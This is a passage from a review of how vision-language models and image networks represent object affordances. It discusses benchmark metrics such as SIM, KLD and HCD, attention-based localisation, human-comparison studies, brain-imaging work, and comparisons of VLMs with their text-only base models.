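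The models did better with food and sports equipment than with construction materials. Jones and colleagues attribute this to training data full of people handling familiar things. That is plausible, but they did not examine the training data, and construction materials may be harder to recognise. A stricter test would describe the robot's shape and strength without naming any action, then change one measurement to check whether the answers changed accordingly.

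### Marking where an action applies

AGD20K, a widely used benchmark for affordance localisation, covers 36 actions and has 20,061 photographs of people using objects and 3,755 photographs of objects. Given an action and a picture of an object, a model must produce a heat map that scores each point in the picture by how closely it is involved in the action. For a motorcycle, the scores should be highest on the seat for "sit on" and on the handlebars for "push".

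Three measures compare the model's heat map with a reference map. For the first two, the numbers in each map must add up to 1. If q is the reference and p is the prediction, then

SIM = Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ) and KLD = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

SIM is the overlap between the maps, so higher is better. KLD measures how badly the prediction fits the reference, so lower is better. NSS rescales the prediction so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, then averages it over the points marked in the reference. An NSS above 0 means the prediction is higher on average at those points than across the whole picture.

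Suppose the reference puts 0.8 of the heat on the motorcycle's seat and 0.2 on the fuel tank. A model that puts 0.5 on the seat, 0.3 on the tank and 0.2 on the wheels has a SIM of 0.7 and a KLD of about 0.3. A model that puts everything on the seat has a better SIM, 0.8, but its KLD is infinite because it gives no weight to the tank. Programs add a tiny number to avoid infinity, but the penalty is still severe. A model that confidently marks a small area can therefore score well on SIM and very poorly on KLD.

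Many localisation methods learn from AGD20K's photographs of people, with only the name of the action as a label. This is difficult because a photograph often shows several actions. Lee, Lei and colleagues (2026) found in *Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models* that 31.7 per cent of these photographs appear under more than one action. For instance, someone brushing their teeth is also holding the toothbrush, and some trained methods produce the same heat map for both actions.

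### Reading a heat map out of a VLM

Lee and colleagues' own method, TokAG, needs no affordance labels. It uses the attention inside Qwen3-VL, a VLM that anyone can download. Attention is a set of weights that control how much each part of the input contributes as the model produces each word or piece of a word (a token). TokAG works as follows:

1. It asks the VLM which part of the object people use for the action, and the model answers in a sentence.
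2. For each token in the answer, it combines the attention weights from all parts of the network into a map over the picture.
3. Another program, CLIPSeg, outlines the object, and TokAG discards any attention outside the outline.
4. It chooses the token with the most attention left and uses that token's map as the heat map.

In symbols, if A is the attention from token t to each point in the picture, and O is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, TokAG chooses the token with the highest

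S(t) = Σ Aₜ(x, y) O(x, y)

The table compares it with other methods on AGD20K's harder test, where the objects differ from those in the training pictures. The table includes a method based on the image generator Flux Kontext and on DINOv3, an image model that learns without captions.

| Method | Trained on AGD20K | KLD | SIM | NSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method in Lee and colleagues' comparison | Yes | 1.243 | 0.405 | 1.368 |
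| Qwen3-VL, asked to draw a box | No | 5.336 | 0.347 | 1.085 |
| The same box, trimmed by a segmentation program | No | 3.229 | 0.438 | 1.189 |
| TokAG, small version of Qwen3-VL | No | 1.060 | 0.455 | 1.514 |
| TokAG, large version of Qwen3-VL | No | 1.043 | 0.455 | 1.549 |
| Flux Kontext's attention to the verb | No | 1.825 | 0.271 | 1.050 |
| Flux Kontext combined with DINOv3 | No | 1.493 | 0.326 | 1.090 |

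TokAG beat methods that had trained for the task, and it located the right parts better than Qwen3-VL did when Qwen3-VL was asked for coordinates. A VLM can therefore contain more information than its answers show. The size of the difference depends on the metric, though. KLD heavily penalizes a box's sharp edges, while on SIM the trimmed box scores nearly as well as TokAG.

The words that TokAG selects, such as "blade", "mattress", "seat" and "handle", give some indication of where the information comes from. Lee and colleagues classed 54 per cent of the selected tokens as meaningful for the small model and 62 per cent for the large one. Many of the rest were words such as "a" and "the". In "cut with a knife", the strongest map often belongs to "a", perhaps because the model is using the picture to predict the next word. Always using the first token gives an NSS of 1.493, close to TokAG's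 1.514, so selecting the token adds little to the score.

These results are consistent with the model relying mostly on what it learned from text. If it learned from text that people cut with blades, it only needs to find the blade in the picture. This would connect the word to a visible part, which is a kind of grounding, but the heat map alone cannot show whether the knowledge of cutting came from text or from pictures.

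TokAG failed on 77 of the 540 test images. Lee and colleagues traced 29 failures to a bad outline of the object and 48 to the choice of token. TokAG had trouble with small parts and with logos, such as the maker's name on a drum. Because it relies on one token, it may also miss actions that involve separate parts in different ways, such as pouring from a jug, which involves both the handle and the spout.

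### Parts and verbs inside vision models

In *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models*, Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) looked for affordance information in image models that don't produce written answers. They kept each model fixed and trained one simple layer to predict, from the model's internal features, which parts of objects afforded each of seven actions. If such a simple layer succeeds, most of the necessary information must already be in the features.

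The models that did best, particularly the DINO family, were generally those that earlier research had found to represent three-dimensional shape well. DINO models learn from images without captions, but their features separate handles, rims and blades. CLIP, which learns from captions, groups things more by category. When Zhang and colleagues added estimates of depth and surface direction, CLIP improved but DINOv2 gained little. These results would make sense if captions rarely mention handles, because training on captions would then do little to make an encoder represent them. But the comparison covers only a few models, which differ in their training images as well as in whether they used captions.

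DINO's representation of a part depends on the object it belongs to as well as on its shape. Zhang and colleagues searched other pictures for features similar to those of a mug's handle. When only ring shapes were visible, the handle matched all of them, whatever their colour or material, but when the whole objects were visible, rings that didn't belong to cups no longer matched.

For actions, Zhang and colleagues used image generators, which must place a hand somewhere on an object to draw a person holding it. They prompted Flux Kontext to add a hand to a photograph of an object, for example to hold a knife, and recorded which parts of the image received attention from the verb. The attention was concentrated where a hand would touch the object, sometimes even when the generator failed to draw the hand. Combining these maps with DINOv3's parts improved all three scores on AGD20K, but the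 combination was still well behind TokAG.

Flux's verb maps are better evidence than DINO's parts that image-text training can link an action to a place on an object, because Flux learned to connect words with images. They are weaker evidence of understanding, because a generator could learn that hands usually appear on handles without representing that a handle makes a cup easier to lift, or that a knife's handle is safer to hold than its blade.

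Finding information inside a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers could test this by blocking a VLM's attention to a jug's handle, checking whether its answer about how to carry the jug changes, and comparing the effect with that of blocking an equally large area elsewhere. Even a successful result would leave out habitats, because AGD20K's measures need a marked region in every reference map. The benchmark therefore can't test whether a model correctly marks nothing when asked where to pour water into an upside-down cup.

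## Comparisons of model and human scene descriptions

Researchers can ask people and models the same open question about a photograph and measure how similar their answers are. Unlike marking answers against a fixed list, this does not require anyone to decide in advance what a church or a footpath affords. The drawback is that a model can score lower for a workable answer because few people would have given it.

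### Measuring distance from human answers

Rosenberg and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind, which led them to analyse captions. They showed 40 photographs of real places to 2,043 people and 18 VLMs from six families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek). They had never published the photographs, so the models could not have trained on them. The 15 tasks fell into five groups: general knowledge, affordances, sensory experience, emotional response, and what might happen next. In one affordance task, people imagined telling a blind person beside them how to walk through the scene, and another was about sitting.

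Most of these tasks have no single right answer, so Rosenberg and colleagues turned every description into an embedding and measured cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity. A raw distance is hard to interpret, because people also differ from one another. They therefore rescaled it into a human-calibrated distance:

HCD = (d − LB) / (UB − LB)

Here d is the median distance between the model's description and people's descriptions of the same photograph. The lower bound, LB, represents ordinary disagreement between people. The researchers calculated it by leaving out one person at a time and measuring how far that person's description was from the average of the others. The upper bound, UB, represents a mismatch. It is the 95th percentile of the distances between people's descriptions of one photograph and the average description of each of the other photographs.

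Suppose LB is 0.30, UB is 0.80 and a model's distance is 0.40. Its score is (0.40 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.20, which is a fifth of the way from ordinary disagreement to a severe mismatch. A model that scores 0 is as close to people as they are to one another. A negative score means that the model is closer to the average human answer than individual people usually are. A score above 1 is very bad, since even a description of the wrong photograph would usually score lower.

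The score also depends on how much people's answers vary from place to place. If people say much the same thing about sitting wherever they are, UB might be only 0.55, and the same model distance of 0.40 would then give a score of 0.40 instead of 0.20. This could matter here because the human descriptions clustered by task rather than by photograph. A task might therefore look unusually hard for models partly because people answer it in similar ways everywhere.

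### The gap on affordance tasks

Models' answers were least like people's on affordance tasks. Across all models and prompts, the affordance score was 0.178 higher than the average of the other four groups (p = 0.0045).

When models received the same instructions as people, sensory tasks were nearly as difficult for them as affordance tasks. The estimated score was 0.18 for general knowledge, 0.17 higher for affordances and 0.16 higher for sensory tasks. Rosenberg and colleagues also tested prompts that they had optimised with GPT-4o and prompts that VLMs had generated. The optimised prompts brought models much closer to people on three groups of tasks, including sensory tasks, but made no detectable difference to affordances.

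In this table, a positive age slope means that older models' descriptions differed more from people's, so newer models had improved. Age is the standardised time since a model's release.

| Task group | Reduction in distance with optimised prompts | Age slope (95% interval) | Scores above 1 (%) | Scores below 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Not significant | −0.005 (−0.03 to 0.02) | 1.2 | 14.0 |
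| Affordances | Not significant | 0.02 (−0.002 to 0.06) | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| Sensory experience | 0.27 | 0.043 (0.01 to 0.07) | 8.6 | 37.4 |
| Emotional response | 0.23 | 0.039 (0.009 to 0.07) | 4.9 | 40.7 |
| What happens next | 0.18 | 0.028 (−0.002 to 0.06) | 0.2 | 54.7 |

Rosenberg and colleagues had only weak evidence for their conclusion that affordance descriptions were not improving in newer models. The interval for affordances only just includes zero, and it also includes slopes larger than the estimates for sensory and emotional tasks, where they did find improvement. The data are compatible with either no progress on affordances or progress as fast as on the other tasks.

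Differences between model families were often as large as the affordance gap. Compared with Claude models, DeepSeek models scored 0.44 higher across all tasks, Llama models scored 0.21 higher, and Gemini models scored 0.12 lower. The average over these 18 models is therefore a poor guide to how the best of them perform.

### Looking for the cause

Model descriptions averaged 56 words, compared with 14 for human descriptions. They were also more repetitive and more positive, scoring 26 on a sentiment scale from −100 to 100, while human descriptions scored 10. These differences in style could make model descriptions less similar to human ones, but they were about equally large in every group of tasks. Style alone is therefore unlikely to explain why affordances stood out, unless extra words reduce similarity more in walking directions than in descriptions of mood.

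Prompt length and hedging didn't explain the gap either. Long prompts might have left some models, especially DeepSeek's, with little room to answer, but the affordance prompts were no longer than the others. Rosenberg and colleagues counted uses of 32 hedging words and phrases, such as "maybe" and "seems". Models used them more than people did, but not especially for affordances.

They also took negative scores as a sign that the models had given generic answers. Only 13.8 per cent of affordance scores were negative, about the same as for general knowledge and far fewer than in the other groups. But this test can miss generic answers. If people looking at a church mention the wooden chairs in front of them and a model writes "there are several places to sit", the model's answer is generic but may still be far enough from theirs to get a positive score.

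The models' image encoders might also have failed to pass on the layout of the scene. To test this, one of the researchers wrote a description of each photograph that included distances and positions. The description of a cathedral mentioned chairs immediately in front and to the left, and an altar about 25 metres ahead, up two shallow stairs. The newest model from each family then did the walking and sitting tasks from these descriptions alone. Their average score rose from 0.16 with the photographs to 0.22 with the text. Scores for sitting rose considerably, while those for walking barely changed.

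As a check, 800 people also did the tasks from the text. Measured against people who had seen the photographs, they scored 0.11 on average (0.04 for sitting and 0.18 for walking). Rosenberg and colleagues inferred that the text contained enough information for people but that the models could not use it, and that the image encoders therefore had not caused the models' failure.

This is good evidence that the models had some difficulty beyond vision, at least with sitting. It doesn't rule out a problem with the encoders, since a model can be poor both at seeing a layout and at reasoning about one. People also had an advantage unrelated to affordances, because they write short answers the way other people do.

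The scores are more encouraging than the conclusion. With photographs, the six newest models were only 0.05 further from the original human answers than people working from text were. Their distance of 0.16 is also less than half of the roughly 0.35 that the first experiment's estimates imply for affordance tasks under the original prompt. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of models and tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with a large gap that newer models have not narrowed.

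In a final test, Rosenberg and colleagues told the same six models that they were standing where the camera was and facing into the scene. This reduced the distance by an estimated 0.007 overall (p = 0.04), a very small change compared with the gap of 0.178. It helped more with sitting than with walking, and it made scores above 1 less common. The researchers took this to mean that giving the viewer's position can help where more spatial text does not. However, their spatial text already gave the viewer's position. The cathedral description starts by placing readers near the front, and it locates the chairs relative to them. The two tests therefore don't cleanly separate knowing the layout from knowing where one is standing in it.

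### Unlike people, or wrong?

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the models' affordance answers as "confidently wrong" because the answers hedged little and differed from people's. But the researchers measured only that difference, not whether the answers were wrong. If most people would direct a blind visitor straight up the aisle and a model suggests going round by the wall, both routes may work. Conversely, a description that matches the usual human answer but omits two stairs on the route would have a very similar embedding, and the visitor could trip.

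Checking whether an answer works requires another kind of evidence. Researchers could ask people to follow the directions or judge whether each suggested seat would hold an adult. They could also use the results to test whether HCD predicts useful answers.

Scores above 1 are harder to dismiss as harmless differences, and Rosenberg and colleagues interpret them as signs that the models misunderstood the task. Only 6.2 per cent of affordance scores were above 1. Sensory tasks had more such scores, and in corrected pairwise comparisons, predicting what happens next was the only group on which the models did reliably better than on affordances. The researchers also list refusals as a possible cause. A model trained to be cautious might decline to guide a blind person through a street, and its refusal would look like a very bad description.

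### When an empty answer counts as a difference

*Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (Farzulla, 2026) shows the danger of mixing missing answers with different ones. An earlier version had reported that most of what VLMs say about a scene's uses depends on the role they are given. Farzulla withdrew this claim in a September 2026 revision after re-examining the raw answers.

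The original study used 479 COCO photographs and seven prompts. In some, the model answered as a chef, a security professional, a child or a wheelchair user. Farzulla compared the words in each pair of answers with a measure called Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two answers share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The average for the Qwen model was only 0.095, from which the earlier paper concluded that more than 90 per cent of a scene description depended on context. But Jaccard similarity counts "couch" and "sofa" as different words, so it cannot measure how much the meaning changed.

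There was also a mistake in the analysis. Of 3,213 usable-looking answers, 363 contained an empty list of objects, and 307 of these came from the chef prompt. The paper said that it had excluded them, but the program kept them in. An empty list shares no words with anything, so all 2,037 comparisons that involved one scored zero. If q is the share of such comparisons, then

J_reported = (1 − q) × J_non-empty

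When q is 0.22, the true average of 0.121 falls to the reported 0.095, allowing for rounding. An empty list may have been a correct answer, for instance if the prompt asked about cooking and the photograph showed a ski slope, or it may have been a failure to answer. The records don't show which.

The error also produced a false finding. Farzulla had used a statistical method to look for patterns across images, prompts and embeddings, and had found one almost entirely specific to the chef prompt, which the earlier paper named the "Culinary Manifold". About two-thirds of the chef answers in that analysis were blank, and all the blanks had the same embedding. On a scale where 1 means the pattern is tied to the chef prompt alone, its score fell from 0.95 to 0.32 when Farzulla treated the blanks as missing, and to 0.47 when the analysis used only photographs with no blanks. Resampling the photographs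 had not exposed the problem because every sample contained blanks.

Farzulla then ran a better-controlled experiment with 48 new photographs. Two models named three visible objects and one use for each, in the role of an ordinary adult, a chef, a security professional or a wheelchair user. Each role came in two wordings, and each model answered every prompt twice with different random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in its output. If roles matter, changing the role should alter the answer more than rewording the prompt or simply asking again. These are the average cosine distances between answers:

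| What differs between the two answers | Qwen3.5-9B | LLaVA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.315 | 0.284 |
| Wording | 0.300 | 0.311 |
| Random seed | 0.295 | 0.341 |
| Photograph | 0.861 | 0.859 |

For Qwen, changing the role made slightly more difference than changing the wording, but the 95 per cent interval for the gap of 0.015 just includes zero. For LLaVA, changing the role made less difference than asking the same question again. This may be partly because answers in different roles shared a seed, which could have kept the models' random choices similar.

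Affordances depend on the agent, so a model should change some of its answers for a wheelchair user. The experiment cannot show whether these models should have changed their answers more, because the prompt allowed an ordinary use whenever the role suggested nothing special, and some ordinary uses, such as holding coffee in a cup, are the same for all four people. Farzulla acknowledges that nobody judged whether the uses were possible.

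Rosenberg and colleagues' measure is better in one important respect because it accounts for how much people disagree. It would be even more informative if researchers reported refusals and failed answers separately, and compared each model's distance from people with how much its own answers vary when asked again.

### Comparing brains with vision networks

Other researchers have looked in the brain for differences between people and models. Clemens Bartnik and Iris Groen of the University of Amsterdam study locomotive affordances, the ways someone could move through a place. *Humans and CNNs see differently* (2023), an early report on their project, describes a set of 231 photographs of indoor and outdoor places without prominent people or objects. Online volunteers marked which of six actions each place allowed: walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating and climbing. They also labelled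 each place's objects, materials, overall layout and type.

Twelve people then looked at 90 of the photographs in a brain scanner. The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare the volunteers' labels with brain activity. They first used the labels to calculate how different each pair of photographs was. A forest path and a cycle lane allow similar actions, so they are close together, while a lake is far from both. They then calculated how different the brain's responses were for each pair. This gave two lists of 4,005 distances. The lists will correlate if the pairs that differ most in their actions also produce the most different brain responses.

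The actions were fairly distinct from the other properties the volunteers had labelled. Distances based on actions had an average correlation of 0.3 with distances based on the other properties, which correlated at 0.61 with one another. Actions matched the activity in three brain areas that respond to scenes better than any other property did. Three older image networks, trained to name types of place, matched actions less well than any other property.

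By contrast, a broad list of activities in the 2018 study by Groen, Greene and colleagues did not predict responses in these brain areas well. Bartnik and Groen suggest that the choice of actions and places could explain the difference. Moving through a place depends on its visible layout, whereas many activities in the earlier list, such as attending a religious service, depend more on custom.

The full study, *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (2025), found that the brain areas represent these actions independently of objects, materials and type of scene. This held for every task people did in the scanner, including one unrelated to the content of the photographs. A follow-up that recorded electrical activity, *Temporal misalignment in scene perception* (2025), detected the pattern within 200 milliseconds. This speed suggests that the pattern doesn't require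 deliberate reasoning, though it doesn't show what people use the pattern for.

The full study also tested a wider range of networks, which matched human judgements and brain responses less well for actions than for objects. Training a network directly on action labels brought it closer to people's judgements, as did using language embeddings centred on affordances, but no network fully matched people. The embedding result supports learning from language, since words supplied something that training on objects and scenes had not.

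*What the human brain can do that AI can't* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was among the models that predicted people's answers less well. Groen said that even the best models "don't give exactly the same answers as humans". People's answers also differ from one another, so it is more useful to compare the models' accuracy with how well one group of people predicts another group's answers. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

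For objects, the best comparison is *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* (Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues, 2025). Eighteen people had their brains scanned while they looked at pictures of faces, bodies, hands, tools, other objects that a person can pick up, and objects too large to pick up. In one area on the left side of the brain, the regions that responded to hands and to tools overlapped, although hands and tools look quite different. The response was strongest for tools, weaker for other objects that a person can pick up, and absent for large objects. The objects had similar shapes, so shape alone could not explain this order.

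Three kinds of image network showed no such organisation and mainly separated body parts from objects. One had been trained to recognise actions, so training on action labels was not enough to produce the human pattern. In a network designed to imitate the layout of the brain's visual areas, hands overlapped with tools no more than with other graspable objects (0.59 in both cases).

Cortinovis and colleagues suggest that hands and tools may be close together in the human brain either because people so often see them together or because people have used tools with their hands. Photographs could show hands and tools together, but they couldn't supply the experience of using them. The experiment doesn't establish which explanation is right. The networks' failure to show the same pattern is only weak evidence against the first, since their training pictures may have shown tools on their own.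 None of the three networks learned from captions, so the results also don't show what a VLM would represent, and a model could encode that a knife cuts without being organised like a brain.

### Does the gap come from lacking a body?

Rosenberg and colleagues consider two explanations for their results: reporting bias in captions, and the models' lack of any experience of moving through a three-dimensional world. They think both could contribute but lean towards the second, because they doubt that sparse captions are enough to explain the gap. Groen similarly argues that people connect what they see with their experience in a physical world.

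The argument relies mainly on ruling out other explanations, but some remain. Developers train models to write long, careful, helpful answers, which may suit a question about a landmark better than a request for quick directions. Rosenberg and colleagues did not compare models with and without experience of movement, so they could not measure what such experience adds.

Their sensory results also complicate the explanation. Better prompts reduced the distance on sensory tasks by 0.27, and newer models did better, even though describing what a place would smell or feel like should depend on having a body at least as much as describing where to sit does. The models had evidently learned something about sensations without having any, but the original prompts did not elicit it. They may also have learned more about affordances than the prompts tried so far have elicited.

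Text can also carry some of the effects of having a body. In *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, GPT-3.5's answers showed hints of the same human-size boundary as people's, but that boundary separates only broad categories of object. Choosing a route around the chairs in a particular cathedral is more demanding, and language is quite possibly enough for separating the categories but not for choosing the route.

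Rosenberg and colleagues could not settle this with only 40 photographs, which they say may not be representative. *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and its design comes closer to identifying the cause of an error. In one version of the task, the model chooses a part of an object and then an action such as pushing or pulling. In another, the question names the part. If a model does badly in the first version and well in the second, it can choose the right action for a drawer but has trouble picking out the drawer. The paper concludes that the bottleneck is finding the part, which would point to a problem with vision more than to the lack of a body. However, it covers only 19 objects with moving parts, and a model that always answered "pull" would be right for ten of them.

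## Whether training on images improves a model's grasp of object use

To find out what images contribute, researchers compare a model trained on images with one that wasn't. The comparison is informative only if the two models are otherwise alike, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o differ in other ways too.

### Comparing a VLM with the model it came from

Many VLMs begin as text-only language models. LLaVA-1.5, for example, began as Vicuna. The two models share most of their design and Vicuna's training on text. If researchers give both the same written questions, without pictures, a difference in their answers should come from LLaVA-1.5's additional training.

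That later training includes captions and written answers as well as pictures, and the extra text could account for some of the difference. Suppose A is the original model's accuracy, B is the accuracy of a copy trained on the new text alone, and C is the accuracy of the VLM. Then

C − A = (B − A) + (C − B)

The pictures contribute only C − B, while comparing a VLM with its original language model measures C − A.

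Earlier comparisons had even weaker controls. In 2023 Lei Li and colleagues introduced VEC, a benchmark of physical concepts such as material and mass. OPT, a large text-only model, did no better than guessing on mass, while models trained with images, including CLIP, did much better. But OPT and CLIP differ in design, size and training text, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of images.

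### Shape, colour and orientation

In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) gave models the picture-matching task that psychologists use with people. Their main model was ImageBind, which takes its text and image encoders from a version of CLIP. They checked, for example, whether the embedding of a sentence about hammering a nail into a wall was closer to that of a picture of a horizontal nail than to that of a picture of a vertical nail.

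ImageBind's embeddings matched the implied shape and colour of objects but not their orientation or apparent size. Many of the differences in cosine similarity were only about 0.01. The other three CLIP models tested all showed the shape result, but only one showed the colour result, which relied on just 12 sets of sentences and pictures.

Orientation is part of an object's habitat, so this failure matters for affordances. The model might have failed to infer the nail's direction from the sentence, or failed to register it in the picture. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues separated these possibilities by adding sentences that stated the feature outright, such as "The nail was horizontal". The table shows where they found a reliable match:

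| Comparison | Shape | Colour | Orientation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence implying the feature, and picture | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sentence implying the feature, and sentence stating it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sentence stating the feature, and picture | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

ImageBind could connect the word "horizontal" to a picture of a horizontal nail, but it did not connect hammering a nail into a wall with the nail being horizontal. The text encoder therefore limited its performance on orientation. A model with this weakness might find the right picture for "an upside-down cup" but not for "a cup left to drain by the sink". Training on more photographs of overturned cups would not help much if the text encoder never had to infer the cup's position from the captions.

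The test in 18 languages suggested that readers may not picture an object's orientation either. They can work it out when they need to, but the embeddings showed no evidence that ImageBind could do the same.

It is less clear that training on images produced ImageBind's success with shape. GPT-2, a text-only model, showed no match between implied and stated features, but ImageBind was not built from GPT-2, and the difference between the two models' results was not statistically significant (p = 0.203).

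Jones and colleagues then tested whether the models could explain human response times. Across the experiments they reanalysed, people took about 47 milliseconds longer to respond when the picture didn't match the sentence. ImageBind's similarity scores helped predict response times for shape but not for the other features. In the combined data, a rise of 1 in cosine similarity went with responses 823 milliseconds faster, so a typical similarity difference of 0.01 would account for only about 8 of the 47 milliseconds. The mismatch still slowed people down after the researchers controlled for the model's scores.

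A fourth experiment compared three models that combine text and images differently. CLIP encodes sentences and pictures separately, ViLT processes them together in one network, and BridgeTower lets its text and image encoders influence each other. ViLT's scores predicted people's response times for shape better than CLIP's, although ViLT had trained on about 4 million image-text pairs and CLIP on 400 million. This could mean people also combine words and perception closely. But BridgeTower predicted the times worse than CLIP, so combining text and images earlier does not reliably make a model more like people.

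### Written questions about the senses

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, compared VLMs directly with the language models they came from. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a sight, sound, touch, taste or smell. One asks which fruit has the roughest skin, and another whether a person's elbows are higher than their hips when their hands are behind their back. These are the percentages of correct answers for the four matched pairs:

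| Language model → VLM | All questions | Visual | Non-visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.6 | 38.3 → 41.6 | 32.6 → 35.3 | 52.4 → 57.6 |
| Mistral-7B → LLaVA-1.6 | 43.0 → 45.6 | 31.4 → 35.9 | 71.9 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2-7B → Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.4 → 51.0 | 39.9 → 41.7 | 73.1 → 74.3 |
| Qwen2-72B → Qwen2-VL-72B | 62.3 → 63.9 | 52.8 → 54.5 | 86.3 → 87.5 |

All four VLMs did slightly better, by 2.3 points on average, but Yang and colleagues concluded that they had no clear advantage. If the models had learned much from pictures about how things look, the gain should have been concentrated in the visual questions. The gain averaged 2.7 points on those questions and 1.4 on the others.

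However, the result depends on the language model used for comparison. Qwen2-VL-7B had been trained to follow instructions, but the Qwen2-7B in the table had not. Yang and colleagues also tested the instruction-following version of Qwen2-7B. Compared with that version, the VLM scored 5.9 points higher on visual questions and 3.6 lower on the rest. This looks much more like a benefit from training on images, offset by a loss elsewhere.

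A second test checked whether a model's embedding of each of 349 sensory adjectives was closer to that of a synonym than to that of an antonym. For example, "small" should be closer to "little" than to "big". The text-only model BERT did best, at 72 per cent, and VisualBERT, a VLM built on it, scored 64 per cent. The newer VLMs all scored within a percentage point of their text-only partners. Models often placed "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", which suggests that the test partly measures sensitivity to spelling.

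Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the models on the multiple-choice questions, scoring 69 per cent, while people scored 86. That model dates from 2024, so the gap is weak evidence about current models. The types of error are more useful. Models did worst on questions about symbols, body positions and changes to shapes, such as which way the opening of a 7 faces after a rotation. Working out where a cup's opening points after it tips over requires similar reasoning.

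Training on text improved some of these answers far more than pictures had. When Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on some of their questions, its accuracy on the rest rose from 58 to 79 per cent. Its accuracy on questions about changes to shapes rose from 43 to 71 per cent. The model may have learned the style of the questions as well as some spatial reasoning. The same training did not significantly improve Qwen2 models.

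### A larger gain, with an unclear cause

Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, reached a more favourable conclusion about images. They compared two text-only Llama 3.1 models with the Llama 3.2 VLMs built on them, using seven sets of written questions. Concrete words, such as "apple" but not "justice", refer to things people can perceive. If pictures teach a model about visible things, the VLM's advantage should grow as the questions become more concrete, and it did at both model sizes.

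The smaller VLM got 77.5 per cent of all questions right and its partner 68.0, while the larger pair scored 85.5 and 78.8. These are the VLMs' gains in percentage points:

| Questions | Smaller pair | Larger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 36.6 | 20.5 |
| Social situations | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| What a pronoun refers to | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| General common sense | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| Harder school science | 12.7 | 2.6 |
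| Easier school science | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 5.8 | 5.3 |

PIQA is the test set most relevant to object use, and it shows by far the largest gains. But its questions have two choices, so guessing would score 50 per cent, and the smaller text-only model scored 35.3. Ignorance about objects would not push a model that far below chance, so the model probably often failed to give its answer in the required form. PIQA supplied 8 per cent of the questions but 31 per cent of the smaller VLM's extra correct answers, and without it the overall gap falls from 9.5 to 7.1 points. Questions about physical tasks are also likely to be concrete, so these formatting failures may have exaggerated the link with concreteness.

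A more basic problem is that the two models in each pair should have given nearly the same answers to text-only questions, whatever the VLM learned from images. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) explains that the company trained the image encoder and the layers connecting it to the language model, but left the language model's parameters unchanged to preserve its abilities with text. The connecting layers do nothing without an image, which is why a Hugging Face script that extracts the language model from the VLM skips them.

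Roy and colleagues nevertheless found differences in the models' attention, embeddings and answers. Either the released models differ in ways that Meta did not describe, or the researchers' software treated the two differently. The embeddings also support a visual explanation less than the paper suggests. Words of similar concreteness were closer together in the VLMs, but the distance shrank at least as much for the most abstract words as for the most concrete ones. In the smaller pair of models, the average distance between words fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for the most abstract and from 0.76 to 0.66 for the most concrete.

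### New knowledge, or better use of old knowledge?

A VLM can improve on written questions without learning new facts. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) tested this for knowledge of categories, such as that a dog is an animal. They turned the labels on photographs into written descriptions and asked seven matched pairs of models yes-or-no questions about them. A description might mention a dog while the question asked about a mammal. A model got credit only if it also answered correctly when the question named each of four wrong categories instead.

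Six of the seven VLMs did better than their partners, but in most pairs the two models did about equally well when asked directly whether, for example, a cat is an animal. The relations among category words inside the two models were also almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.95. Qin and colleagues concluded that training with images had mostly helped the models apply what they already knew. To check whether the VLMs had memorised the answers, they also removed the scene descriptions, and most VLMs then did little better than chance.

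The smaller Llama pair was an exception, because its VLM also differed from its partner on the direct questions. This is some evidence that the released Llama models process text differently, contrary to Meta's description.

The same could happen with affordances. Practice answering questions about scenes might help a model apply what it already knows about cups to the kettle request, without teaching it anything new. The model would still understand requests better, but practice with written scenes might work just as well, in which case the improvement would not be due to the images.

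### Visual features and actions

None of these tests separates how an object looks from what people do with it. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It uses ratings of about 4,442 words, in which people judged how strongly they experience each thing through sight, touch and other senses, and through actions of the hand, foot, mouth, torso and head. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini for the same ratings.

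GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained on text alone. All four models agreed with people less about the senses than about qualities such as pleasantness, and agreement on the motor features was generally weak. GPT-4 matched people better than GPT-3.5 did, especially on features linked to vision. To compare gains fairly, Xu and colleagues converted each correlation r with

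z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which gives more weight to improvements near 1. The table combines correlations from the 2025 paper and from its earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), with the gains in z that follow from them:

| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easy the thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 | 1.26 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
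| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Actions of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
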